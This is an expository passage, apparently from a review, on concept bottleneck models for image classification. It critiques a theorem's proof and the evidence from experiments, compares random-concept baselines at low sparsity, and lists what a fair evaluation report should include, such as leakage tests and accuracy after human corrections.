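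For example, take an embedding of 512 numbers and a list of 50 concepts. The middle column below shows how much of the rule the concepts can miss, as a share of its squared weights, before the concept model does worse:

| Training pictures | Limit from the theorem | Limit for a head trained on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 400 | 16% | 19% |
| 500 | 2% | 2% |

The last column is there because the theorem's proof contains a mistake. The proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a product with the product of two pseudoinverses, which is not valid in general. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the right answer and the only concept score both equal the first. One training picture with the embedding (1, 1) and the answer 1 is enough for a head to learn the correct weight of 1, but the proof gives it a weight of 1/2. The theorem actually describes a model fitted to the whole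 embedding and then projected onto the concept directions. For normally distributed embeddings, a standard regression formula gives the limits for a head trained on the concept scores themselves. These limits are nearly the same as the theorem's, so the practical conclusion still holds.

Both columns assume that the embeddings vary equally in every direction and that the true answer is an exact linear function of the embedding. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar acknowledge that the first assumption may fail on real data.

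The second theorem covers misleading backgrounds. If most cats in the training pictures are indoors and most dogs outdoors, a concept introduces more bias the more its direction overlaps with "indoors" or "outdoors". A concept whose direction is perpendicular to both, as "floppy ears" might be, introduces none.

#### What the tests support

The evidence is strongest for small training sets. On a food dataset, a texture dataset and CUB, the concept model beat a linear probe when there were fewer than about ten training images per class, and the probe did better when there were more. This agrees with the corruption study, in which the probe had about 27 training images per bird species and beat every CBM.

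Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also report better accuracy on shifted data, but these tests are less convincing:

- With cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, the concept model did better than the embedding, and its lead grew as the training set became more unbalanced. The researchers had checked by hand that the concept list contained no surroundings, so the model benefited from a person's knowledge of the shift.
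- The concept model won all 12 comparisons in which a familiar object appeared in a new context, usually by more than 10 points. However, each test set contained only one of the two classes, such as dogs on shelves. A model that labelled every picture "dog" would have scored 100%.
- After training on 750 pictures from CIFAR-10, the concept model recognized 78.8% of ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and the probe 70.4%. With so few pictures, a probe that has 512 weights per class is likely to overfit unless a penalty restrains it. The researchers fitted the linear models in their main experiments by exact linear regression and mention no penalty.

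The choice of concepts made a large difference by itself. The researchers had GPT-4 propose concepts, dropped those whose scores hardly varied, and kept only those that lowered the error on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, their list beat the label-free CBM's list by 7.3 to 17.7 points.

Interpretability therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. A short, well-chosen concept list can improve it when labelled pictures are scarce or a known background is misleading. The theory doesn't predict that concepts will help against noise or fog, so it is compatible with DCBM's large loss of accuracy on corrupted bird images.

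### Why equal accuracy says little about the explanations

A CBM that matches its linear probe's accuracy may have learned good concepts, or it may have rebuilt the probe from meaningless scores, as the CBMs with random concept vectors did. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove an upper bound on the average squared error when a layer of K random concepts is used to copy a linear classifier. The bound is proportional to 1 − K/d, where d is the embedding's dimension, so it reaches zero when K equals d.

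In practice, far fewer concepts can be enough. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), a CBM with 64 random concepts reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The label-free CBM's ImageNet list has about nine times as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions. With an unrestricted head, almost any set of that many vectors could match the probe, regardless of how the vectors were named.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. This table gives accuracy at an NEC of five. Their own model, VLG-CBM, learns from concepts that an object detector has located in the training images.

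| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

When the number of concepts is limited, named concepts usually outperform random ones, but in the last row random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. The ResNet-18 representation may already separate the species so well that five arbitrary directions are enough to classify them. A random baseline is therefore still needed when NEC is low.

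Training with few weights per class does make the displayed explanation more complete. When researchers kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, the label-free CBM changed 49% of its predictions, so an interface that listed the model's top five reasons would often leave out evidence that decided the label. VLG-CBM, trained with five weights per class, changed only 0.12% of its predictions.

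### What a fair report should contain

To let a reader separate the costs and judge the explanations, a report on a concept model should include:

1. **A matched model without concepts.** For a frozen backbone, this is a linear probe with the same training pictures and an equally well-tuned penalty. The report should say whether the CBM also had concept labels that its rival lacked. Zero-shot accuracy is a useful addition if the backbone allows it.
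2. **Clean and shifted accuracy for every model,** with separate results for each shift and the variation between training runs. The developers should choose the final version on validation pictures, not on the test set.
3. **The size of the explanation.** This means the length of the concept list, the number of weights per class, and how many predictions change when only the displayed concepts count.
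4. **A random concept layer** of the same size and sparsity.
5. **Concept accuracy on the shifted pictures,** measured against labels for those pictures.
6. **Tests for leakage.**
7. **Accuracy after realistic corrections,** if people will correct the model in use.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by retraining a model after randomly reassigning the concept labels among the training pictures. Accuracy above chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, then indicates leakage. Another of the paper's tests replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values. This raised the accuracy of most models tested but sharply lowered the label-free CBM's, a sign that its head relied on something other than the concepts.

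*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage using the concepts whose true values are least related to the label. It trains one classifier on those true values and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the label much better than the true values do, the model is leaking information about the label into its concept scores.

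To evaluate corrections, *Measuring What Matters* proposes comparing the corrected CBM with an uncorrected standard network. A CBM that starts 4 points behind but gains 6 from the corrections an expert has time to make ends up 2 points ahead. When the aim is to automate routine work, the paper calculates the work saved as the share of cases the model decides minus the average share of concepts that people check. A model that decides 70% of cases while people check 10% of the concepts saves 60% of the work. The model must still meet a fixed accuracy target on the cases it decides.

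The dataset also limits what such a report can establish. Of the 123 papers on concept models that *Measuring What Matters* surveyed, 72 used CUB, whose concept labels are noisy, sometimes missing and partly subjective. Correcting a bird's attributes also has no clear practical purpose, so a hospital can't use the accuracy lost on CUB to decide how much accuracy to give up for explanations its doctors can check.
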